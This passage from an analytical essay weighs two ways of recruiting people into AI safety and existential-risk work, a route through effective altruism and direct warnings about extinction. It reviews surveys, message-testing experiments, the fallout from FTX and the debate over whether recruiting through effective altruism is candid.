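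She also collected the stories of nine people in the field, chosen partly because they illustrate her case. Catherine Brewer, who works on AI governance, fits the altruism-first route. She found 80,000 Hours while searching online for career advice, read MacAskill's book *Doing Good Better*, joined the effective altruism group at Oxford and argued about AI with friends there until she became absorbed in the subject. Adam Kaufman, a researcher at Redwood Research, had thought since childhood that superintelligence would be frightening if anyone built it. At Harvard he joined a reading group run by the university's AI safety team, made most of his close friends there and went on to MATS. He does not trace his interest in AI to any other cause.

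Others took both routes. Ryan, who helps to lead MATS, read LessWrong in high school but did not expect powerful AI soon. He came back to the idea through effective altruism around 2020, and his main concern then moved from climate change to nuclear winter and, after he read Ord's *The Precipice*, to AI. Nanda, the best-known advocate of leaving out the philosophy, read Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel at 14, and it led him to both LessWrong and effective altruism. He spent time with the Cambridge effective altruism group but still expected to work in finance until a call with 80,000 Hours and a year of internships changed his mind. He had therefore been in contact with the movement for years before he started this work.

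A survey that allowed one answer per person would have to count Ryan and Nanda under one route or the other. Kaufman's account also shows that the direct route has a social side. He thought that being around clever people who planned careers in AI safety was probably necessary for him to consider one seriously. People who favour the altruism-first route often say the same about effective altruism groups.

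80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a 2026 guide to recruiting and training people for AI safety, reports that the number of people working full time on catastrophic risks from AI grew from a few dozen in 2017 to over a thousand by 2025. It also reports an estimate that programmes will train about 2,000 AI safety research fellows in 2026, along with some 300 fellows in other kinds of work. If both figures are about right, a single year's trainees outnumber the whole workforce that Open Philanthropy's advisers could have drawn on in 2020. Conclusions about people who entered the field before then may not hold for those entering now.

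The closest available figure to a yield comes from BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. According to 80,000 Hours, it has reached more than 7,000 people since 2021, and nearly 1,000 of them now work full-time in AI safety. That would be about 14%, far above the invented yields used earlier to compare the routes, but those applied to everyone who heard a pitch, while BlueDot's students had already decided to take a course. Some would also have entered the field anyway. For illustration, 80,000 Hours assumes the courses deserve a tenth of the credit, which leaves nearly 100 recruits attributable to them, or 1.4% of those reached.

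We can't count BlueDot's alumni as recruits of the direct route, because its virtual seminars mix members of effective altruism groups who came on a friend's advice with engineers who saw an advertisement. We also can't work out what share of the field BlueDot supplied. Nearly 1,000 alumni out of a little over 1,000 workers would mean that almost everyone in AI safety had taken the course. More likely, the workforce has grown since it was counted, or the two totals are based on different definitions of an AI safety job.

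MATS recruits people at a later stage still. About 2,200 applied for its summer 2026 programme and about 120 received offers, according to an unsigned analysis of MATS data. In its advice to applicants, MATS says it draws on engineers, undergraduates, doctoral students and policy professionals, among others, and expects them to be familiar with the risks from AI already. Participants have therefore learned about those risks somewhere else, and their professional backgrounds don't show whether they did so through Singer's writing, Yudkowsky's writing or the news. A 2025 survey of 123 former participants covered where they worked now and how MATS had helped them, but not how they had first become concerned.

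*New talent is coming to AI safety* provides the clearest evidence about people arriving from outside. It describes interviews with 18 experienced professionals from technology, law, government, healthcare and other areas who were trying to move into the field. They cited worry about existential and catastrophic risk, a wish to use their experience, and a sense of responsibility strengthened by parenthood or closeness to the technology. Five interviewees thought that public discussion of AI risk was now reaching professionals well beyond the existing community, just as upheaval in government, charities and large technology companies was putting experienced people on the job market.

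These people sound much like the recruits Zabel hoped a direct appeal would find. But most came forward after reading an earlier article on the same subject, so they aren't evidence of how common such people are. Many were also still looking for work. One of them said that hiring in AI safety relies on signals inherited from effective altruism and academia. Five people on the hiring side described questions that were meant to assess values but in practice tested familiarity with the community, such as which events a candidate had attended. If employers prefer candidates who know the community's vocabulary, a direct appeal could persuade many able people who are never hired, and a count of the workforce would miss them.

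None of these sources gives the share of recent entrants to AI safety who came by each route. For biosecurity, they don't even include a recent count of who is entering the field or where they come from.

### The people nobody counted

A better survey of today's workforce would fill some of these gaps, but it would still leave out nearly everyone the recruiters had reached. Rose described his data as "primarily" about success stories. It included very few people who had started towards longtermist work and then turned away, and none whom the ideas had put off completely. The closest evidence comes from a question about negative feelings, in which people who had stayed complained more about organisations and writings linked to the rationalists than about others.

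Suppose, with invented figures, that 400 people work in a field and all of them remember exactly how they got there.

| | People reached | Now in the field | Yield | Share of the workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism-first route | 100,000 | 300 | 0.3% | 75% |
| Direct route | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 25% |

A perfect survey of the 400 would find that three-quarters had come through effective altruism, because it reached ten times as many people as the direct route. Its yield is less than a third of the direct route's, so a reader who concluded from the survey that effective altruism recruits three times as well would be wrong.

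The survey shows only the last column. To get from there to the yields, we need to know how many people each route reached, because

ratio of workers = ratio of people reached × ratio of yields.

In the example, one route supplied three times as many workers as the other because it reached ten times as many people, with 0.3 times the yield. A route that supplies three times as many workers has the higher yield only if it reached less than three times as many people. For most of the 2010s, effective altruism had student groups, conferences and career advice, while hardly anyone ran an equivalent programme on extinction alone. Effective altruism may well have reached more than three times as many people, but nobody has counted them.

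The same reasoning applies to the 2023 answers. Yudkowsky's writing was a top influence for 37 people and Singer's for 14. If Singer has had even half as many readers as Yudkowsky, a smaller share of his readers went on to this work because of what they read. That is to be expected, since Singer writes mostly about poverty and animals. But some of Yudkowsky's readers also went into effective altruism first, and a name on a list of four influences doesn't show which influence came first or whether the person would have taken up the work without it.

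The organisers of a survey can distort the shares further by inviting people they know. Suppose the organisers of the invented survey know 80% of those who came through effective altruism and 40% of those who came directly. They would invite 240 of the first group and 40 of the second, and report that 86% of the field came through effective altruism. Open Philanthropy required invitees to be comfortable with questions about the movement, which would also have raised effective altruism's share in its results, though nobody knows by how much.

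Surveys of people in the field also understate newer routes, because people take time to enter it. Rose found a gap of about two to four years between a typical respondent's first contact with the ideas and the point at which advisers noticed them. Someone who first took AI risk seriously in 2025, after a news report, might not show up in such a survey until 2027 or later. Until then, the direct route would have reached them but not yet recruited them.

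Counting everyone reached would correct these errors, but a recruiter would still have to guess what happens when a route expands. The 10,000 people in the example who heard the direct appeal may have been unusually receptive, perhaps because they were already reading about AI. If 0.2% of the next 90,000 join, that adds 180 workers and brings the direct route's total to 280 from 100,000 people reached, slightly fewer than the altruism-first route recruited from the same number.

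## What happens when people are told directly about the danger of extinction?

Unlike surveys of people in the field, experiments can include people who hear the case for existential-risk work and decide against it, because the researchers choose who hears it. Most experiments so far test how people outside the field judge extinction, or how a warning changes the answers they give a few minutes later.

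### Is extinction worse than near-extinction?

A direct appeal relies on people agreeing that extinction would be bad, and most do. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) surveyed 183 Americans, and 78% called human extinction bad. Their average rating of how strongly it needs to be prevented was 6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

Schubert and colleagues then used a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit to test a narrower intuition. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. A large majority ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst. Those participants then said which difference was greater, between no catastrophe and 80% dead or between 80% dead and everyone dead. The first difference involves four times as many deaths, so someone thinking mainly about the victims will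 choose it. People who think mainly about the lost future will choose the second, and Schubert and colleagues counted those who did as finding extinction uniquely bad.

They gave 1,251 British and 855 American adults one of five versions of the question.

| Version | British adults who found extinction uniquely bad | American adults |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% |
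| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% |
| Reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% |

In America, the difference between the results for sterility and the plain question was small enough to be due to chance. The percentages also leave out anyone who ranked the outcomes in an unexpected order. Even if we count all of those people as not finding extinction uniquely bad, the reminder doubles the share who do, from 19% to 39% in Britain and from 16% to 33% in America.

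The reminder was a few sentences explaining that humanity could recover from a disaster with survivors and go on to a long future, but not from one without any. Participants did not have to accept that future people matter as much as people today. A recruiter can therefore help some people see why extinction differs from other disasters without teaching them longtermism, though half of the British participants still disagreed after reading the reminder.

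People already devoted to preventing extinction gave very different answers. Of the 28 who saw the plain question and ranked the outcomes as expected, 24 found extinction uniquely bad. Schubert and colleagues suggested that this judgement may be a key motive for taking up the work. But they had recruited these people through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, where many had probably met Parfit's argument or a similar one. Some may have reached the judgement after joining. Nanda's appeal depends only on the weaker claim that extinction would be terrible.

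### A priority, but not the first

People can agree that reducing the risk of human extinction should be society's very highest priority and still want society to spend its money on something else. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026) reports that 63% of 185 Americans agreed with that claim in 2022. In 2024, another 251 Americans ranked reducing the risk against seven other issues. On average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transport and car crashes.

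The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, and about three-quarters put it at 1% or more, so the low ranking did not come from thinking extinction almost impossible. Nanda wanted to persuade people of a 1% chance from AI alone, but most of these participants already accepted at least a 1% chance from all causes together. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve the top priority, the median American in the 2022 group said 30%.

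These figures may not mean much, since many people struggle with probabilities and the wording of a question can change their answers a lot. In an earlier study, only 3% of people who were asked when humanity would die out gave a date within the next 100 years.

Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first considered a risk to a city of one million people, so that the much larger stakes of extinction would stand out. This lowered how likely they thought extinction had to be for preventing it to become the top priority, from a median of 20% to 9.5%. But they were no more willing than the other half to put resources into preventing extinction instead of causes such as healthcare and education.

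In the other experiment, some of the 568 American participants received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. Most of them did the practice exercises correctly, but the trained group gave extinction no higher priority than the untrained group. The trained group's median estimate of the probability of extinction was lower, at 5% compared with 12%.

This second result matters for the altruism-first route, whose defenders argue that practice in expected value prepares people for the case about extinction. Because people were randomly assigned to the training, its effect can be separated from differences in who chooses to take it, and here it did not prepare them. An eight-week course might do more than fifteen minutes of training, but people who take one have usually chosen to, so its effect is harder to isolate.

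A recruit also has to believe that their own work could help. Coleman and colleagues asked participants to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various actors could reduce the risk if they wanted to. Participants gave governments 5.8 and a typical citizen 3.0. Someone with these views could believe everything a recruiter said about the danger and still conclude that governments should deal with it.

### What a warning changes

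*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports the largest experiments on this question for AI. In them, 10,800 people saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of present harms or a benefit. Reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe and no less concerned about current harms, according to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people perceive AI. Participants still worried much more about the current harms.

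Noah Wilson, who wants to build a mass movement for AI safety, found a stronger response in a pilot study. He gave each of 100 Americans one of four texts about the dangers of AI, which took about three minutes to read on average. Afterwards 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophic risks, including 21% who were much more concerned. About 80% said they supported federal regulation more than before.

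Wilson's design makes these figures hard to rely on. Twenty of the participants were his friends and family. Everyone read a warning, so he had no comparison group. He also asked people how the text had changed their views, rather than measuring their concern before and after, and people who have just read a warning can guess which answer the researcher hopes for. Wilson cites a medium effect size as evidence that the texts changed people's views, but that statistic measures how much the four texts differed from one another in their effect, and those differences could easily have arisen by chance.

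In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans gave their views before and after reading extracts from published articles that warned of catastrophe and other severe harms from AI. They took part between January and May 2026. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society, and the data were about 147,000 times more likely if opinions had shifted than if they had not. They were also less confident that testing can make AI safe, but part of that change may be due to differences between the questions about testing asked before and after.

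The result was inconclusive on whether the warning changed participants' belief that humans might lose control of AI, which is the belief a warning about AI and extinction most needs to produce. Hou and colleagues included the warning only to check that a single session could change anyone's views, so they did not compare the warned group with the participants who read neutral texts about AI. The study also ended before the AI incidents and public warnings of the following summer, so a similar group today might start out more worried.

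A public talk gives people more time to think than a short text does. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spent about 35 minutes questioning him and raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions afterward. About 180 people attended, and 89 filled in matching surveys before and after the event.

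*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. These are the midpoints of neighbouring answer ranges, so the median moved up by one range. The average rose only from about 51% to 57%, and 61% of people gave the same answer both times.

The talk's title had probably kept many sceptics away. Before it began, 93% of these people already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 public statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Rethink Priorities put the same statement to American adults in June 2023, 26% disagreed. The Harvard study also had no comparison group, and the speaker was one of the two people who wrote it up.

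Its most useful result for recruiters is that the talk moved newcomers more than it moved people who already knew the arguments. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised it and two lowered it, though ten people are too few to say much about experts in general. Only 13 of the 89 were students or postdoctoral researchers, the people most likely to be choosing a career.

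### Which name do people like?

Recruiters have argued for years about what to call this work, mostly without data. Rethink Priorities ran pilot studies in which about 2,100 American adults saw various names, their descriptions or both, and rated how much they liked them. "Longtermism" got low ratings in every version, while "global catastrophic risk reduction" did fairly well in all of them. "Existential security" was also unpopular as a name, but people liked it better once they had read what it meant.

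In a similar study of about 1,200 British adults, AI safety, pandemic preparedness and global catastrophic risk reduction were the most popular. Effective altruism was only slightly less popular, and longtermism was by far the least popular. People most wanted to learn more about global catastrophic risk reduction and AI safety. They liked pandemic preparedness but were much less curious about it, perhaps because they had already learned as much as they wanted to know during COVID-19.

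These results support recruiters who would rather name a specific danger than a philosophy. They give less support to Thaya's view that the name "effective altruism" drives people away, since the British public liked it about as much as action on climate change. But Thaya was worried about talented people choosing a career, and people can like the name without wanting to work under it.

Intuition seems to be a poor guide to these results. Before they came out, Rethink Priorities let people bet on six of the comparisons through Manifold, a forecasting site, and the favoured answer was wrong in four. For example, the bettors wrongly expected the British public to prefer effective altruism to global catastrophic risk reduction.

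A smaller pilot, Rethink Priorities' *Longtermism summary*, tested arguments instead of names. On average, people supported the argument that we have a special duty to those in need today, and were neutral about the argument that influencing the distant future matters much more than anything else. Yet Schubert and colleagues had changed many people's judgement of extinction with a short reminder about the future. Getting people to think about future generations may be easier than getting them to put those generations first.

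### Does fear put people off?

Warnings of extinction could also backfire. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that reminders of death make people defensive, so they dismiss the message or cling to what they already believe. It adds that most people underestimate exponential growth and struggle to relate an unprecedented disaster to their own lives.

An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages about AI on 1,063 American adults. In each of 15 rounds, participants saw four messages and picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best, and those about existential risk did worst. Even among people aged 18 to 24, existential risk ranked only fourth out of six themes.

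That is a good reason not to open with extinction when asking the general public to sign a petition, but it is weak evidence about the effects of fear. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which are also about mass death, did better than those about existential risk. In focus groups, people kept bringing up teenagers who had died by suicide after talking to chatbots. Rethink Priorities had also found that Americans liked pandemic work just as much when the description mentioned man-made diseases that could destroy humanity. People in these studies were willing to think about death, but extinction caused by AI may have seemed remote or hard to picture.

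Average appeal may also be the wrong test for recruiters, who need only a few people. A message that fails to persuade 980 out of 1,000 people is a success if the other 20 take up the work. Trippenbach and colleagues say that early warnings of mortal danger moved people in AI safety, themselves included, to act. They take this as a sign that such people are unusual, which is a concern for a movement that needs public support, but a recruiter might want to look for more people like them.

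The studies of warnings found no sign of a backlash, but they could easily have missed one. The Harvard audience became more worried, more confident in their estimates and slightly keener to make the risk a priority, but people who prefer not to think about death were unlikely to attend a talk called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody checked whether the people who became more worried later avoided the subject or burned out, as the psychology professor who replied to Alexander feared.

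There is better evidence that a message can strengthen people's feelings without leading them to do more. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,654 American parents to read a factual climate report, a letter from an imagined person in the future or a letter from their own future child. Both letters increased parents' empathy for future generations, but neither had a detectable effect on their support for climate policy or their donations to an environmental charity. Warnings about extinction may work differently, since empathy is different from fear and most parents had probably made up their minds about climate change long before. Even so, a recruiter who judged the letters by the feelings they produced would have thought they worked.

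### People who could do the work

AI researchers already have many of the skills that AI safety needs. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* compiles several studies of their views in 2021 and 2022. Vael Gates interviewed close to 100 researchers, and only 39% had heard of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. That figure is surely out of date, but the researchers' reasons for staying away may still apply. Some thought the problem was important and said they would work on it, or had already tried. Others felt unqualified or wanted more published research first, and a stronger warning would not have addressed either concern.

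Marius Hobbhahn, then a doctoral student, spoke to more than 100 academics about AI safety and found that the less experienced ones were more sympathetic. A 2022 survey of machine-learning researchers also found more concern among those who had worked for five years or less. Hobbhahn advised people to explain the problem rather than try to win academics over, to take criticism seriously, and to start with papers that other academics already respected.

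In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares (2025) argues that people who believe AI could kill everyone should say so plainly and treat it as a serious, sensible concern, because listeners notice when a speaker seems ashamed of a belief. His evidence was how prominent people responded to his book before publication. Of seven national security professionals he and Yudkowsky approached, five praised it strongly, one gave a qualified statement and one had no time. Prominent people to whom they had a slight personal connection, such as the economist Ben Bernanke and the actor Stephen Fry, also responded well, and most offered an endorsement.

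Soares acknowledged how selective this evidence is. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most elected officials declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book in private, but none would endorse it in public. Most people who work in AI, a group that includes many of those best able to do the research, also declined to comment. Their employers may have preferred them to stay quiet, so their silence doesn't show that they disagreed.

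Writing a favourable quotation for a book cover takes a busy person very little effort compared with changing careers. A friend of Soares who had helped draft an AI safety bill in California was impressed by the endorsements, but pointed out that bluntness working in 2025 did not mean it would have worked in 2023.

Soares and Nanda both favour a direct appeal, but they disagree about whether to argue from a smaller risk than one believes in. Soares thinks people who believe the chance of disaster is large do a lot of damage by saying that even a very small chance deserves attention. Nanda deliberately argued for only a 1% chance, though he thought the true figure was much higher. The surveys by Coleman and colleagues give Soares some support, since most people already accepted a 1% chance of extinction and ranked it below education, though a higher figure might not move them either.

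A commenter on Soares's essay agreed that people should state their concerns plainly, but thought they should also acknowledge which claims listeners may doubt. The commenter had once been criticized for giving a talk that treated strange beliefs as obvious. This is close to Hobbhahn's advice and seems especially sensible when talking to experts.

### From concern to a job

Before someone who hears a warning does any existential-risk work, they have to become concerned, believe that the danger is real and that they could help, be willing to change what they do, and apply for an opportunity and get it. The studies stop measuring at different steps.

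| Study | People | Compared with | Furthest step measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi | 10,800 | Other headlines | Concern |
| Wilson | 100 | Other warnings | Concern and support for regulation |
| Hou and colleagues | 97 | Their own earlier answers | Belief |
| Kestin and Soares | 89 | Their own earlier answers | Belief and support for making the risk a priority |
| Coleman and colleagues, two experiments | 1,568 | People without the exercise or training | Belief and priorities |
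| Trippenbach and colleagues | 1,063 | Other messages | Which message people found most compelling |
| Powdthavee and colleagues, on climate | 1,654 | People given a factual report | Donations |

The only figures about career plans come from 61 people who answered a survey for AGI Safety Fundamentals, an introductory course. According to *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, the vast majority said they would look for a job, internship or fellowship next. These people were already interested enough to answer a survey about AI safety, and the survey recorded their plans, not whether they carried them out.

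None of these studies measured applications or career changes. Wilson, Hou and colleagues, and Kestin and Soares all questioned people straight after the warning and did not contact them again, so we don't know whether the effects lasted even a week.

A message that does well at an early step can still recruit fewer people. If *c* is the share of listeners who become concerned, *w* the share of those who are willing to change their work, *a* the share of those who apply and *h* the share of applicants who succeed, then the yield of a direct appeal is

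*d* = *c* × *w* × *a* × *h*.

A calmer message could recruit more people than an alarming one, even if Wilson's method ranked the alarming one far ahead. Suppose an alarming message worries 79% of listeners, as Wilson's texts seemed to, and 2% of the worried are willing to change their work. If half of those apply and 5% of applicants succeed, roughly the rate at MATS in 2026, the message yields about four recruits from every 10,000 listeners. At the same application and success rates, a calmer message that worries only 40% but leaves 5% of them willing to change their work yields five.

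## What are the costs of relying on one gateway?

Depending on one route could be a mistake even if it wins the most recruits per listener. If most of a field's new members come through one movement, a scandal in the movement damages the field too, and people who dislike the movement may never take up the work.

### After FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried seemed a safe example of the altruism-first route's success when Thaya named him at the end of August 2022. Táíwò and Stein, in *Is the effective altruism movement in trouble?*, describe how MacAskill had pitched Bankman-Fried, then an undergraduate at MIT, on earning to give. Bankman-Fried made a fortune from his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, and became one of the movement's largest donors. The exchange collapsed about ten weeks after Thaya's post, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

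Effective altruism lost Samuel Bankman-Fried's funding, which had dried up for good according to Axios' *The hit to effective altruism* (2022). The movement also lost goodwill. Carmichael (2023), in *What Can the Philanthropic Sector Take from the Downfall of Samuel Bankman-Fried*, notes that the charges against Bankman-Fried intensified existing criticisms and suspicions of effective altruism.

The best evidence on how members reacted comes from Rethink Priorities' *FTX Community Response Survey Results*, which 1,312 people answered in December 2022. They rated their satisfaction with the community about half a point lower, out of ten, than they remembered it being before FTX collapsed. Fifty-eight percent said the crisis had made them concerned about the organisations that run the movement, and 31% had lost substantial trust in its leaders or public figures. Only 25% had new concerns about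 its principles.

The most important figure for recruitment is that 38% were less likely to associate themselves with effective altruism in public. A year later, 31% of the 398 people in Rethink Priorities' *Updates on community health survey results* said they had stopped referring to "EA" while still promoting its ideas or projects. Fifteen percent had stopped promoting it temporarily, and 6% permanently. People most commonly first hear about effective altruism through personal contact, so the movement loses a recruiter when a member stops mentioning it. Members who drop only the label may still recruit, and some may even have switched to a direct appeal by inviting friends to work on AI safety without naming the movement.

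Rethink Priorities called the fall in satisfaction after FTX's collapse significant but small, which some commenters thought too reassuring. One said that averages on such scales nearly always lie between 7 and 9.5, which would make the half-point fall about a fifth of the usable range. Another, responding to *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?*, expected the loss of trust in leaders to make it harder for the movement to reach new people and grow. Satisfaction had not recovered a year later, averaging 6.77 compared with 6.99 just after the collapse. People who left in disgust were also unlikely to fill in either survey.

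Neither survey covers potential recruits, such as a student who skipped an introductory talk after reading about the fraud. The results also don't show whether fewer people went into AI safety or biosecurity. Within the movement, people who gave higher priority to global poverty and mental health were more worried by the crisis and more reluctant to associate with effective altruism afterwards. People who gave higher priority to existential risk and other longtermist causes were less worried, but satisfaction fell by similar amounts in both groups.

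Any gateway can suffer a scandal, so adding a second one may not reduce the average loss, but it can make a total loss less likely. Suppose a field recruits 100 people a year through one gateway, which has a 10% chance each year of a scandal that closes it for the year. The field loses ten recruits a year on average. If it instead recruits 50 people through each of two gateways with the same odds, it still loses ten a year on average. If the scandals are independent, the field loses some recruits in 19% of years instead of 10%, but the chance of losing all 100 in a year falls from 10% to 1%.

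That independence is doubtful in practice. Coefficient Giving pays for both effective altruism groups and AI safety programmes, and many of the people who run them know one another. A second gateway with the same funder and leaders gives much less protection than the calculation suggests.

### People who stay away

Thaya complained that the movement's name and focus put off people who would gladly work on one of its causes. Some people also reject the whole philosophy. In Current Affairs' *Why Effective Altruism and "Longtermism" Are Toxic Ideologies* (2023), the historian Émile P. Torres argues that both ideas have worrying dystopian tendencies. A reader who agrees might still want to prevent an engineered pandemic, but probably wouldn't look for a way to do it at an effective altruism conference.

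In 2023 the organisers of the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting of people who work on building the effective altruism movement, sent a survey to 54 AI safety experts, and 19 replied. Justen, Base and Li, who worked at the Centre for Effective Altruism, report that a majority agreed that most organisations with an effective altruism brand should drop it if they want to contribute to AI safety. Thirteen experts also rated how favourably the movement is viewed by people outside it who do important AI safety work. Their answers split evenly between favourable and unfavourable, with several neutral.

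The experts who worked on AI governance agreed most strongly that the field should include many more people who are not into effective altruism. They agreed much more strongly than the technical researchers did, though Justen and colleagues warned that such small groups may differ by chance. A real difference would make sense, since governance work depends on cooperation from officials and campaigners who may distrust the movement, while a technical result is equally useful whatever people think of its author.

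The forum's organisers also put many of their questions to the wider community, and organiser Michel summarised the 36 replies. Some respondents feared that close ties between AI safety and effective altruism would make other groups sceptical and hinder joint work on policy. Some also thought the association might deter talented people from joining either. These answers probably don't represent the community, because the organisers advertised the survey in only one forum post.

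The gaps in the AI safety workforce suggest that its usual sources are too narrow. The 19 experts wanted more information security specialists above all, and many also called for senior machine-learning researchers and policymakers with technical knowledge. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* describes a strong supply of young technical researchers, but a shortage of senior ones to mentor them and a weaker route into policy. Student groups are a poor way to reach a security engineer with 20 years' experience, especially when the successful groups are concentrated in a few universities.

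Dropping the effective altruism label might not attract senior engineers. They may be staying away because the jobs pay less, or because few of the jobs suit someone so senior. Direct recruitment through student societies and junior fellowships would miss the same people.

### Does the route change the work?

Many of the experts who wanted organisations to drop the effective altruism brand also thought that contact with the movement improved people's work. The survey asked whether, among equally talented people interested in AI safety, engaging with effective altruism generally made their work better or worse, with "better" meaning more likely to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The 14 who answered gave an average rating of 4.9, which suggests a modest benefit if the scale ran from 1 to 7 with 4 as neutral. It apparently did, since Justen and colleagues describe an average of 4.0 on the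 next question as an even split.

About five respondents said that sustained contact with effective altruism helped most people, for example by teaching them to reason carefully, take the risks seriously and set sensible priorities. But respondents also thought it could harm people's work by giving them a reputation for belonging to a cult, or by directing promising researchers towards abstract or unproductive projects.

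The Centre for Effective Altruism's staff could invite only experts they knew of, and they acknowledged that they were less likely to know people who think the movement makes AI safety work worse. Those who replied may also have been friendlier to the movement than those who did not. If the 40 invited experts who did not answer this question were only mildly sceptical, with an average of 3.7, the average for all 54 would be about 4.0, or neutral. The respondents also gave only their impressions of other people's work, and nobody compared the work itself.

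Someone can value effective altruism's ideas and still want organisations to drop its name. After FTX collapsed, members lost confidence in the movement's institutions much more often than in its principles. Programmes that recruit directly could therefore teach the movement's useful habits without using its name. The experts disagreed about whether people building the AI safety field should try to make some of the movement's principles central to it.

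### Is it fair to invite people to help the poor?

Thaya feared that newcomers would feel duped, and Zabel felt uneasy about introducing people to effective altruism in general when she expected them to end up focusing on one cause. In Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt makes the much harsher accusation that the movement's founders planned from the first day to use global poverty to attract people and then move them on to AI.

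Weiss-Blatt quotes many of the movement's members. In 2011 a high-school student remarked on a public forum that the group that became 80,000 Hours always seemed to talk about "lives saved". An influential member replied that this was the right public face, and that committed members could later hear about existential risk and direct resources to it. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote that he valued the other parts of effective altruism only as a way to bring more people into "the actual plot". Alexander, who later argued for opening with the risk of extinction, wrote in 2015 that supporters of AI safety charities should be "kind of quiet about it" in public.

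These quotations show that some influential people recommended saying little about existential risk to outsiders, but not that the founders shared a plan to deceive. MacAskill wrote openly on LessWrong in 2012 that people who think about effective altruism often conclude that existential risk is among the most important causes, and that anyone who takes the arguments for this seriously will see global poverty as dwarfed by it. That same year, Karnofsky, whose organisation supplied the movement's charity recommendations, publicly rejected MIRI's case for donations. Yudkowsky wanted malaria nets to be the movement's public face, but he didn't control what effective altruists told newcomers.

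Techdirt also cites a 2018 plan in which the Centre for Effective Altruism described its recruiting as a funnel. The centre thought it more important to get a few people all the way through than to move everyone to the next stage. But the stages ran from audience to leadership, so they measured involvement rather than belief in AI risk. Weiss-Blatt treats the two as the same because deeply involved members tended to favour work on existential risk. That pattern could arise because involvement changed people's minds, or because people who already favoured such work were more likely to become deeply involved.

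Newcomers can still be misled even if nobody conspires to mislead them. Jan Kulveit, who joined in 2016, was happy to discover that leading members considered existential risk the top priority, but was uneasy about the gap between what they believed and what the introductory material emphasised. With some exaggeration, Kulveit compared the movement to a church that offers outsiders simple ideas and keeps very different ones for people further in. Sam Hilton, who organised groups for the movement, felt in 2020 that an adviser at 80,000 Hours had a hidden agenda to push people towards AI. Hilton and Kulveit both stayed involved, so people who left may have felt more strongly.

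Organisers can honestly expect newcomers to change their minds, just as a teacher can expect most students to find an argument convincing and still let them reject it. It becomes dishonest when organisers hide something that would affect a person's decision to come, such as what the group's leaders work on or what they hope new members will do. A 2019 guide for effective altruists recommended mentioning a wide range of causes, even when a conversation focused on one, so that people would not feel they had been lured in. That helps, but a student who hears AI mentioned once in a list still won't know that it may dominate the next meeting unless organisers say so. One respondent to Michel's survey suggested asking members of university groups whether they felt pressure to prioritise a particular cause.

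Separating existential risk from effective altruism could create a different problem of candour. A participant in the 2022 exchange argued that people who try to help others effectively keep concluding that they should prevent existential catastrophes, and that playing down this connection because it sounds strange would be almost intellectually dishonest. So a new name does not solve the problem for a charity group that hides its opinions about AI, or for an AI safety group whose organisers hope to turn its members into effective altruists.

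### What other causes lose

Singer wanted existential-risk work to continue, but not as the public face of effective altruism. Asked about the movement's biggest mistakes in *Peter Singer on being provocative, EA, how his moral views have changed* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2019), he said its focus was too narrow. He thought far fewer people would respond to an appeal about extinction than to one about poverty or animals. He believed the movement could transform philanthropy, but said most donations come from people who give modest or moderately large amounts rather than from billionaires. He thought the best way to attract those people was to show them how much they could do for someone in extreme poverty.

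Singer argued that longtermists would also benefit from people coming to effective altruism because of poverty, since some of them might hear the arguments about the long-term future and become talented researchers. He drew a comparison with the animal movement, which many people first joined because they cared about cats and dogs. Singer had criticised that focus, but he acknowledged that some of these people later learned how many more farm animals suffer and went to work for those animals instead.

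Wiblin replied that the causes need different kinds of movement. Almost anyone can donate to a poverty charity, so that cause benefits from a large membership. Work on existential risk may depend more on a few people who can influence policy or do difficult research. He wondered whether the two groups should use different names, and Singer agreed that this might help the others make their views clear.

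Another concern, besides publicity, is that viewing current problems through the risk of extinction can make them seem almost negligible and can justify almost anything that improves humanity's chances of survival. Singer (2021) gave this warning in *The Hinge of History*. He recommended reducing the risk in ways that also help people alive now or in the near future, and suggested that helping people escape poverty and get an education might be as useful as almost anything else. A reader of the column objected that fighting poverty is very unlikely to reduce existential risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. The reader has a point about how to prevent extinction, but the objection doesn't address Singer's concern that people who focus on extinction may neglect everything else.

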